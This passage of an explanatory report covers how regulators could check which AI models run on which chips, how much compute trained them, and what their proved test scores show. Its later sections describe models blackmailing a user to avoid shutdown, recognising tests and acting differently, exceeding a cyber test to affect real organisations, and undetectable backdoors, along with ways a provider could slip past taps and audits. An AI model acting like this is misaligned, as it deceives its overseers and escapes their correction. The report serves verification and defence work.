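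Each chip could also keep a protected count of the attested reports it has signed, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that an inspector can tell if the owner withholds any. If the count is 5,000 and the owner hands over 4,998, two are missing. A stricter design would slow chips down unless they regularly received permission to continue, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. However, whoever grants permission could then switch off another country's computers.

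Both designs require very secure chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected computing technologies. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Recording everything that crosses a boundary

The most detailed design for catching undeclared work at a known site is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya. He wants a system that rival states could add to existing data centres within months. Its main evidence comes from *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. It works as follows:

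1. The two sides draw a boundary around a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and put a tap on every link that crosses it. A simple piece of fused glass fibre can copy the light in a cable, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope.
2. The tap hashes all the traffic in small groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The provider receives the same hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
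3. The provider keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of which hashes belong to which requests and file transfers.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The provider has to put the matching data into a sealed facility at its own site.
5. Inside, computers trusted by different parties rebuild the request, run the model again and check that the result explains the traffic.

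The tap fills the main gap in the provider's own log, because the provider can't leave out traffic that the tap has already hashed. The hashes also tie the work to a time and a group of servers, which a proof of inference doesn't do. A provider could still label a secret answer as an ordinary file transfer, but the verifier would catch the false label if it picked that record to check.

Cankaya's plan B would use zero-knowledge proofs instead of the sealed facility but keep the taps. The provider would prove that the data behind a chosen hash came from an approved model, and no computer the verifier controls would need to handle the data. For an ordinary floating-point model, an exact proof would have to reproduce the order in which the chips rounded their numbers, which Cankaya calls an open problem.

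He estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests a day, and that another 100 chips using zkLLM could check about 11,000 requests in that time by making proofs for a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. This figure depends on the taps, because it covers only requests in the records the verifier samples.

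### What a tap misses

A tap records only what crosses the boundary. Once the provider has loaded the data for a training run, the servers could work for weeks and send out little until the new model is finished. Inside the boundary, chips exchange intermediate results in larger and faster flows, which Baker and colleagues put at around 100 gigabytes a second between servers and terabytes a second between individual chips. A tap there would have to take samples, because even the slower flow would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody yet has a complete method for confirming from such samples that only the declared program ran. If the chips encrypt this traffic, the owner would also have to share the keys.

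A provider might also send data around the tap, such as by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks it is unrealistic to block these routes completely, but that filters, shielding and jamming could keep them below kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a 200 GB model would take about 50 years. But if each token of text takes 17 bits, the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens a second, enough for a secret model to answer a favoured customer. A limit that prevents the theft of a new model may therefore be too loose to enforce the approved list.

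If the verifier accepts small differences between the recorded answer and the recomputed one, a provider could also hide messages in ordinary answers by encoding them in those differences. Cankaya proposes making the recomputation exact. The provider records the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and the number of requests in each batch, and the sealed facility uses these details to reproduce the rounding.

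The full system doesn't exist yet. Banks, network operators and defence agencies already use taps, but Cankaya says his design still needs engineering tests and attempts by skilled attackers to defeat it. He also assumes that guards and cameras will watch the taps and cables, and that inspectors will check samples of the equipment.

### Asking what is in memory

An unapproved model has to be in a server's memory before it can run. In a *memory challenge*, the inspector requests randomly chosen pieces of data that a server should be holding and times the reply. A server can read its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow reply may mean that the data is elsewhere.

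The inspector can use the same method to show that a machine has no room for anything besides the approved model. Suppose a server has 1.46 TB of memory and the approved model takes up 200 GB. She fills the remaining 1.26 TB with random numbers, which the provider can't compress, and then asks for some of them back. If the provider has kept a second 200 GB model in memory, about 16% of her numbers are missing. If she asks for twenty numbers chosen at random, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one missing, provided that the server can't get the missing numbers from another machine.

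The server can't do normal work during this test, because it needs the same memory for customers' conversations. Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. The result also doesn't cover the period before or after the test. But if the inspector fills both memory and disks, any model that runs afterwards has to come in from outside, where a tap can record it.

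According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Baker has proposed memory challenges, which are cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased its memory, as a basis for showing what a data centre is doing. The workshop discussed them as a possible way to avoid replacing or modifying data-centre hardware. Cankaya warns that precise timing may require a separate device for each server. As far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use timing to tell one server's memory from another's.

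### Measuring power and chip time

Electricity meters can show when chips are working and how hard. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare these measurements with the work a provider declares.

The simplest is to count the hours during which chips were active and calculate how many of them the declared work should have taken:

explained chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation).

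*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. In the example, 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. Serving the trillion tokens takes about 23,600 of those chip-hours at 40% utilisation and about 236,000 at 4%. If the inspector assumes 40%, she will accuse an honest provider with slow software. Assuming 4% would avoid this, but a dishonest provider could then serve its customers at 40% and use nine-tenths of its chips for something else without being detected.

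Utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the model, the chips and the software. The inspector should therefore measure the utilisation that the approved model can reach on the provider's type of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest helping providers whose utilisation is lower than this.

Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips consume. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data the chips move, their clock speed and their temperature. Meta's training speed for Llama 3, for example, varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

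The inspector could instead compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern she expects from the declared work. Training and inference may have different patterns even when they use the same amount of electricity. To learn the expected pattern, she needs to run the work on similar chips or model it in detail. Nobody knows how well a provider could disguise secret work by imitating an approved pattern.

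A provider could also exaggerate its declared work to account for the unexplained hours, for example by claiming calculations it never performed. With proofs of inference for a sample of requests, the inspector can calculate their FLOP from the registered procedure instead of accepting the provider's figure. She still has to check for duplicates, because a provider can run a request once and list its valid answer many times.

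Sensors work best for finding large discrepancies. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes their readings as noisy and coarse, so they also reveal fewer commercial secrets. If a hostile state controls the data centre, outside measurements are likely to be harder to manipulate than reports from equipment inside it. Inspectors would still need to look for unmetered power cables and generators.

### People who would know

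Large AI projects involve many people. Published papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Anyone involved might report a secret project or contradict the official account in an interview.

A whistleblower who is under surveillance may have no safe way to send a message. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the inspectors, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out. There, employees could check their employer's declarations against what they have seen and report any mismatch. An engineer might not know that a training run was illegal but could notice that her cluster is missing from the declarations. Rewards can also help, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers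 10–30% of the fines that result from their information.

These methods are weaker against small violations, because a handful of people could put an unapproved model on one rack, while hundreds might know about a major training run. Large projects may need fewer people too as AI takes over more engineering work. To check compliance with the approved list, the regulator should also invite reports from customers' employees, since someone at a favoured customer probably knows that the company is getting a different model.

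National intelligence agencies don't need the suspected party's cooperation to look for undeclared computation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a violation, which makes it hard to convince other countries.

### When the provider is a powerful state

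Ansari's ratings of his twenty mechanisms fall as the adversary becomes more capable. He considers nine adequate against a company or other deployer with few resources, but only two against one with moderate resources: attested hardware and cryptographic signatures on the actions of AI agents. He rates seventeen inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The other three, which he rates partly effective, are attested hardware, signed agent actions and limits on how many requests a customer can make.

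Most of the seventeen measures depend on the company that serves the model, and a powerful state can build its own service, so even "partly effective" seems a generous rating for request limits. Ansari reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state that wants a secret model for its own agencies does not need one.

He rates proofs of inference inadequate because none of the companies he surveyed offers them. If one did, that objection would no longer apply, but a state could still prove every answer it disclosed while running another model in a building inspectors don't know about.

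Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about verifying states because they consider different evidence. Ansari's list covers mechanisms that operate when a model is in use, and doesn't include chip registers, site inspections or whistleblower programmes. Most of Baker and colleagues' six layers assume an agreement under which states admit inspectors and let them install equipment. Without one, a state checking on another would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence agencies.

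### Computation abroad and on private machines

A provider could declare all the computation in its domestic data centres and still rent undeclared chips in another country. A domestic regulator can require the company to declare all the chips it owns or rents anywhere, and can check the declaration against its accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, which an auditor should notice. A few chips rented through a foreign subsidiary would be much harder to spot.

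The regulator also needs help from the country where the chips are. Ansari notes that the user, the company answering the request, the chip maker and the data centre may all be in different countries. Baker and colleagues suggest export controls to keep AI chips concentrated in states that cooperate. Host governments and cloud companies could also have a duty to report violations. They should usually notice violations before a foreign inspector, so if they fail to report one, they may be complicit.

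Some services split one model across many computers with different owners, possibly in several countries, so no single site has enough activity to attract attention. A chip register would help if these computers used data-centre chips, but not if they were ordinary consumer machines.

Regulators have even less to monitor when somebody downloads a model with public weights and runs it on a private computer. No provider keeps a log, and the only network traffic may be the original download. Ansari's fallback is to regulate the hardware, but a register of every gaming computer would be very intrusive. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave such small-scale use out of their system. They expect violations to become easier as chips improve and models need less computation, so they see verification as a way to watch the most capable models while society prepares for others to catch up.

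A regulator with a list of approved models should therefore define its exclusivity claim narrowly enough to check. It could state which chips the claim covers, for what period, and how much unexplained computation it will tolerate. Inspectors could use taps, memory challenges and interviews to test the claim that only approved models ran on 10,000 specific registered chips in May, but they have no comparable way to test the claim that nobody in the country used an unapproved model.

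## Verifying how much computation trained a model

Some rules depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Suppose a provider wants a model on the approved list and asks to skip some of the tests because training took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Proofs of inference can't help the inspector check this claim because they don't cover where the weights came from. The provider could make the same proofs whether it trained the weights for a week, trained them for a year, or stole them from a competitor.

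### Estimating the total

For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, a common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the model on a token takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training then adds a *backward pass*, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Every matrix multiplication in the ordinary pass leads to two more in the backward pass, so the total is six FLOP per weight per token.

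Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. A model of the same size trained on fewer than about 4.1 trillion tokens would have stayed below it, so the inspector can't tell from the size alone whether a model crossed the threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, *P* should include only the weights that each token uses. Counting all 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick instead of the 17 billion in use would make the estimate more than 20 times too high.

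The inspector can also estimate the computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. In one of their examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second. At 50% utilisation, this is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

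The two methods rely on different records, so a verifier can use one to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second each, these chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer logged 130 days for such a run, the verifier would ask what the chips were doing for the remaining 63 or so days.

### What the EU counts

Under the guidelines' general rule, a developer should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the Commission lists several exceptions.

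| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the weights, in the main training run or in fine-tuning before release | Yes |
| Generating training text that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including text the developer discards |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating training text that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model from which this one learns (*distillation*) | No |
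| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
| Safety evaluations and other tests | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The legal total can therefore differ from the number of operations the chips performed. Training software often discards intermediate values and recalculates them later, and an inspector working from power readings would include this repeated work. The legal total can also depend on what the developer publishes. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts unless the text is publicly accessible.

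The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported figure, so the provider's 8 × 10^24 could be an acceptable estimate of a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The reported figure would have to be below about 7.7 × 10^24 to rule this out. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

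Companies that modify other people's models also need a reliable count of the compute used. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the rules cover such a company only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could apparently use more compute than the EU threshold to modify that model without taking on a provider's duties.

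### Proofs about training

An *execution proof* shows that the developer carried out every update to the weights as stated. It covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the weights, all on committed data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, the proof fails if the developer skips or reorders updates, or uses data that the stated policy doesn't allow. Since the proof fixes the number of updates and the work in each one, an inspector can use it to count FLOP.

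An outcome proof shows only that the finished model reaches a stated score. Xia and colleagues describe a version in which an auditor chooses the inputs and the developer proves the score of a committed model. The computation needed to produce the proof doesn't depend on how many training steps the developer took, which makes this proof much more practical for a large model but also means it can't establish how much computation the training used. If one developer reached the score with 10^24 FLOP and another needed 10^26 because its data was poor, both could prove the same result.

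Execution proofs have so far covered only small models or small changes to larger ones. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training and handled networks with tens of millions of weights. The later system VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single update to a small adapter for a model with 13 billion weights. These systems require integer or similar fixed-point arithmetic, whereas developers train the largest models in floating point. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) found that training in fixed-point arithmetic can still produce accurate models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still lists efficient checking of training as an open research question, partly because training takes far more computation and data than inference.

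*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that save work by proving only a sample of the training updates. It also points out that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

An inspector could instead recompute parts of the run. In a method that Baker and colleagues describe, the developer saves *checkpoints* (copies of the weights) at intervals, and trusted computers repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A dishonest developer might submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, or join the records of two different runs, leaving only one false transition for a random check to find. Possible defences include random starting weights, a random order for the data, and tests of whether each checkpoint has memorised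 the data used just before it was saved. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and somebody may find a way around them.

### A design for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues proposed a system that combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the inspector's computers never handle the weights. They designed it for *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, and only for dense models. It would work as follows:

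1. The developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. This covers the model's layers, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, and the rule for drawing each batch of data.
2. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. It can also commit to a limit on the total FLOP. The specification itself stays secret.
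3. The inspector picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
4. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so it can't change an earlier one without changing all the later ones.
5. Network taps, or network cards running attested software, hash the messages that pass between servers.
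6. The inspector signs the end of the chain and reveals a random number that she committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and values she will check.
7. For each chosen step, the developer loads the saved weights and repeats the calculation. It then proves that the sampled values match the published hashes, follow from one another and agree with the messages the taps recorded.

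The taps provide the only record the developer doesn't write. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. As with a committed log of answers, the inspector's selection has to stay secret until the developer has fixed its records. Her own commitment to that selection prevents her from changing it later.

The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, so the developer doesn't have to convert the model to whole numbers. Floating-point rounding rules out Freivalds' test, because the test's two sides would round in different places and even a correct product would usually fail. The developer instead proves individual entries of the product, adding terms in the same order as the chips did. For each multiplication and addition, the proof checks the sign, exponent, digits and rounding, which takes about 90 constraints.

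The inspector checks 4,605 random entries of each sampled product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^-20.

Each proof also carries a running total. If *F*(*t*) is the number of FLOP after step *t*, the proof checks that

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + FLOP for step *t*, and *F*(*t*) ≤ the committed limit.

The number for each step comes from the secret specification, so the inspector can verify the limit without learning the model's layout.

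### How a developer might hide compute

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold could secretly train a larger model, take more training steps or use more data. Peigné and colleagues expect all three to be easy to detect. Wider layers would not match the shape of the committed weights, and extra layers would break the sequence of values passed between layers. Extra training steps would produce more rounds of network messages than there are steps in the chain.

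If the developer trains on *a* times as much data as it committed to, only 1/*a* of the steps use committed data, so the chance that *Q* random checks all miss the extra data is *a*^−*Q*. Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the data it committed to, and 49 checks give the same chance of catching one that used 10% more. The researchers estimate that checking a compute limit in these ways would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

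Sampling is much less likely to catch a single false step. An inspector who checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps has a 1% chance of picking it. One false step hardly affects the total computation, but a developer could use it to replace the weights with those of a model it had trained secretly elsewhere. This is the same problem as joining the records of two runs. Instead of random checks, Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that need little computation on every part of the run, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

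### Estimates nobody has measured at full scale

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Part of the system | Estimated addition to training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Target for improved software; an existing method adds 1.6–3.3% |
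| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | Calculated from 81 TB of storage |
| Proofs for a mixture of small and large checks | About 0.33%, or $326,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |

Nobody has built the complete system, so these totals are unmeasured. The measurements that do exist may not hold for a larger run. The overhead of repeatable arithmetic rose from 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with 8,192. The test also left out *tensor parallelism*, in which several chips share the work of one layer. Existing settings that make communication between those chips repeatable reduce bandwidth by 64–89%, so the researchers propose writing new software for it.

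Storage could also cost more than the table suggests. If the inspector may choose any step of a 100,000-step run, the developer has to keep about 81 petabytes of weights or be able to recreate them exactly from occasional checkpoints.

The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Three of the thirteen open problems they list are on the critical path. Developers need a fast, repeatable way to run the backward pass through the attention layers. Inspectors need a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to values in the model. Somebody also has to prove a complete backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million weights. The 36-month estimate is best read as a target, because the researchers would have to redesign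 the protocol if that proof turns out to be impossible.

### Why the overhead estimates differ so much

Peigné and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 5 × 10^5. At that ratio, proving a 67-day run would take the same chips about 90,000 years. A much lower estimate, 2–10%, does not come from faster proofs.

An H100 performs about 2 × 10^14 multiply-add operations each second during training. Peigné and colleagues assume that a chip can prove a million constraints a second. At 90 constraints per operation, that is about 11,000 operations a second, so proving every operation this way would take nearly 20 billion times as long as the training.

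Their design avoids this by proving very few operations. The $326,000 in the table pays for only ten complete steps out of 100,000, plus thousands of smaller checks. Even a "complete" step involves sampling. In their worked example, the developer proves 4,605 of the roughly 34 million entries in one matrix product. Most of the 2–10% comes from slowing down the run so that it can be sampled later, and the proofs add little.

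The two figures could both be right, because the higher one is for proving the computation itself and the lower one is for a statistical check backed by hashes and network records. If 1% of the steps are false and the inspector samples 1,000, she has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all. That is good enough for many regulators, but far weaker than the roughly 1 in 2^100 chance of error that designers want from a full proof.

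The higher estimate, from 2025, may also be out of date for whole-number arithmetic. FlashProve proves inference with about 72 times the GPU time needed to process the text. Training adds the backward pass and the updates, but a full proof of whole-number training might now need much less than 500,000 times the computation. Developers would first have to train in whole numbers, and Peigné and colleagues know of no leading model pre-trained entirely in 8-bit whole numbers.

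### Training that the design does not cover

The basic design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which now include many of the largest models. Its specification fixes every calculation in advance, but these models choose experts for each token as they run. To cover them, the developer would also have to commit to those choices and prove that the model picked the experts with the highest scores.

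It also leaves out *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Because the training text doesn't exist before the run, the developer would have to commit to the random seeds and the scoring method instead, then prove that the model produced the sampled answers. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a fixed rule can score, since a scoring model would need its own training record.

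Two other gaps concern the network. A run may span several data centres, with different companies controlling the links between them, and the inspector would need to combine records from all of them. Within a server, chips exchange data over internal links that the taps can't see. Having the chips sign hashes of this traffic might solve this, but current chips don't have the necessary functions or speed.

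Hardware faults make failed checks harder to interpret. Chips occasionally produce a wrong value without reporting an error, and the researchers expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. A developer could try to disguise deliberate changes as such faults.

For the EU threshold, the first two gaps matter most. The computation counted toward it includes reinforcement learning and the generation of private training text, so even a perfect proof of pre-training would cover only part of the total.

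### Earlier and parallel runs

A legal ceiling applies to all the computation that counts towards a model, but a proof of training covers only one run. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer secretly trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses its weights to start a declared run of the same size. The declared run is below the ceiling, but the total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The commitment prevents the developer from changing the starting weights later, but Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't yet prove where those weights came from.

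For a model trained from scratch, the developer could derive the starting weights from a public random number by a fixed rule and prove that it did so. If training starts from an older model, the developer also needs a proof for the older model's training run. The inspector should check that the older run ended with the weights the new run started from, and then add the computation totals of the two runs.

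A model can depend on computation from several training runs. A developer could train two models in parallel with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and average their weights, which the EU would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It could also use a secret model to write private training text. The dataset commitment fixes the text but doesn't show who or what wrote it. Baker and colleagues suggest asking developers to trace a random sample of their data to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated it.

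The inspector also has to connect the training proof to the model that customers use. Otherwise, the provider could prove a small training run and serve a model from a larger one. The final weights in the training record should match the registered model. If the provider serves a whole-number version, as FlashProve requires, either the provider has to prove that it converted this version from those weights, or an evaluator has to confirm it.

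None of these checks would reveal a run that the developer left out of its records, so the inspector still has to account for how the chips were used. The example site with 10,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so a verified run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 23 days. If the chips had been busy for 60 days, the other 37 would be enough for a second run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold on its own.

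## Judging safety and lawful use

Even if the inspector knows which model the provider serves, what its chips did and how much computation trained the model, the regulator still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to stay on the approved list and whether people are using it lawfully. The provider can prove some of the calculations behind that decision, such as what the model scored on a fixed test or that an answer passed a safety filter. People still have to choose the test, set the filter's limit and decide how much risk to accept.

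### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate proved test scores for many kinds of model. The provider commits to its weights, runs the model on every question in a public test, and makes a proof of inference for each answer. Anyone can then check the proofs, mark the answers and calculate the score. A later proof against the same commitment shows that a customer's answer came from the model with that score.

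For a test with *N* questions *x*ᵢ and correct answers *a*ᵢ, the provider proves that it knows weights *W* and a random number *r* such that

*c* = Com(*W*, *r*) and *s* = (1/*N*) × Σ *G*(*F*(*W*, *x*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ).

*s* is the score, and *G* is the marking rule, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The provider can publish all the answers with their proofs, or make a further proof that reveals only *s*. Hiding the answers stops competitors from training a copy of the model on them. But South and colleagues point out that an auditor who has the answers can find problems that don't show up in an average, such as a face-recognition system that works much better on white men than on other people. A model might also refuse 99% of dangerous requests and fail only on those about one virus. A safety regulator should therefore insist that at least its evaluator sees the answers.

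In 2024, the method worked only for tiny models. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 weights, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token test answers would have taken 32 days. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove a 400-billion-weight model's answers to all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions in about a day and a half. FlashProve's default proof covers the last token, which is enough for a multiple-choice test because each answer is a single letter.

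Once the provider has committed to its answers, the inspector could instead check 299 of them at random, as she does with its log. A provider that wanted to escape detection could then add little more than one percentage point to its score.

Longer answers are harder to score. If a test asks for a program, a proof of the score also has to cover running the program. If another AI model scores the answers, that model needs its own cryptographic commitment. In some tests, people have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks depended heavily on its scoring decisions.

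*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes ZKMLOps, a framework for making such proofs a routine part of running an AI system. Before anyone makes a proof, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer write down the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it concerns (from preparing data to monitoring the model in service), the item to check and the proof system they will use. In tests on small models, the coordinating software added a stable amount of time, which became a smaller share of the total as the proofs grew larger. The researchers recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits and present the proofs as evidence for an auditor to weigh when deciding whether a company complied.

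### Proving that a filter ran

A provider could also prove that a safety filter checked an answer. Let *V* be the weights of a small model that scores how dangerous a conversation looks, and let *d* be the commitment to *V*. For a prompt *x* and a delivered reply *z*, the provider would prove that:

1. it knows weights *W* and *V* that match the registered commitments *c* and *d*;
2. the main model's answer is *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*);
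3. the filter's score *H*(*V*, *x*, *y*) is below the registered limit and *z* is *y*, or the score is at or above the limit and *z* is the standard refusal message.

The third condition shows that the provider obeyed the filter as well as running it. When the filter blocks an answer, the provider can keep *y* secret along with the weights, so the inspector can confirm the block without reading, for example, instructions for making a weapon. The extra computation should be modest. A filter with a billion weights would add roughly 6% to the work of proving a model that uses 17 billion weights per token.

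The proof establishes that the score was below the limit, but the answer could still be harmful. Suppose that 1,000 of the provider's 10 million daily requests are for help with a weapon, and that the filter blocks 99% of these and 1% of harmless requests. Each day, ten dangerous answers would get through with valid proofs, and the filter would block about 100,000 harmless requests.

In a reply reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that missing very few dangerous biology requests means wrongly blocking a significant number of legitimate ones, and that some competitors advertise their looser rules. If each provider set its own limit, competition would push providers to loosen it, so the regulator should set a minimum standard.

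A user can also spread a dangerous request over several harmless-looking messages. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth. The registered filter should therefore read the whole conversation, and the proof should cover all of it.

### What a proved score leaves open

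A proved score is useful only if the test measures the danger the regulator cares about. In an example from Anthropic that Ryan reports, a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to direct a person in crisis to help. Small choices also matter, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options. The regulator should set these details before the test, because otherwise a provider could try many versions and prove only its best result.

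Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and the models threatened to reveal his affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* notes that the researchers had tried to produce blackmail and closed off the models' other options. A proof could show that a particular model wrote the threat, but it would not help estimate how often the model would make such threats in ordinary use.

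Even careful measurements may not settle a decision. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological risk, expert graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it.

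The test questions may also have been in the training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR uses, have public solutions. A model that memorised those solutions would get a genuine, provable score that overstates its ability. A model could also memorise the expected refusals in a safety test. Commitments are a partial remedy, because a model cannot have trained on questions the regulator wrote after the provider registered the model's weights. It may still have trained on similar questions, though, and the regulator needs new ones for the next model because the provider sees the questions when it runs the test.

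A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Show Me You Comply* cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software reduced emissions only under test conditions. A language model could do something similar with unchanged weights, because a test prompt and a customer's prompt are different inputs. The provider could then prove that the approved model produced both the safe answer in the test and the dangerous answer to the customer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The evaluator can reduce this problem by studying real conversations from the provider's committed log, with proofs that the approved model wrote the answers.

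A model given new tools can behave in ways that earlier tests could not reveal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. An evaluator can't tell from those results alone how much safer the newer models are.

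### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A dishonest developer could build a model that passes every test but contains a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret key can trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find.

Their first construction works on any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Take one that approves or rejects loan applications:

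1. The developer creates a pair of keys for digital signatures and builds the public key into the model.
2. The altered model reads some unimportant digits of each application, such as the pence in the applicant's income, as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original model.
4. Anyone with the secret key can make tiny changes to an application so that it contains a valid signature.

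An evaluator who can only submit applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. If each random test has a 1 in 2^128 chance of success, 10^18 tests would have only about a 1 in 2^68 chance of finding it. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, that the evaluator has realistic computing power, and that she can't see the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

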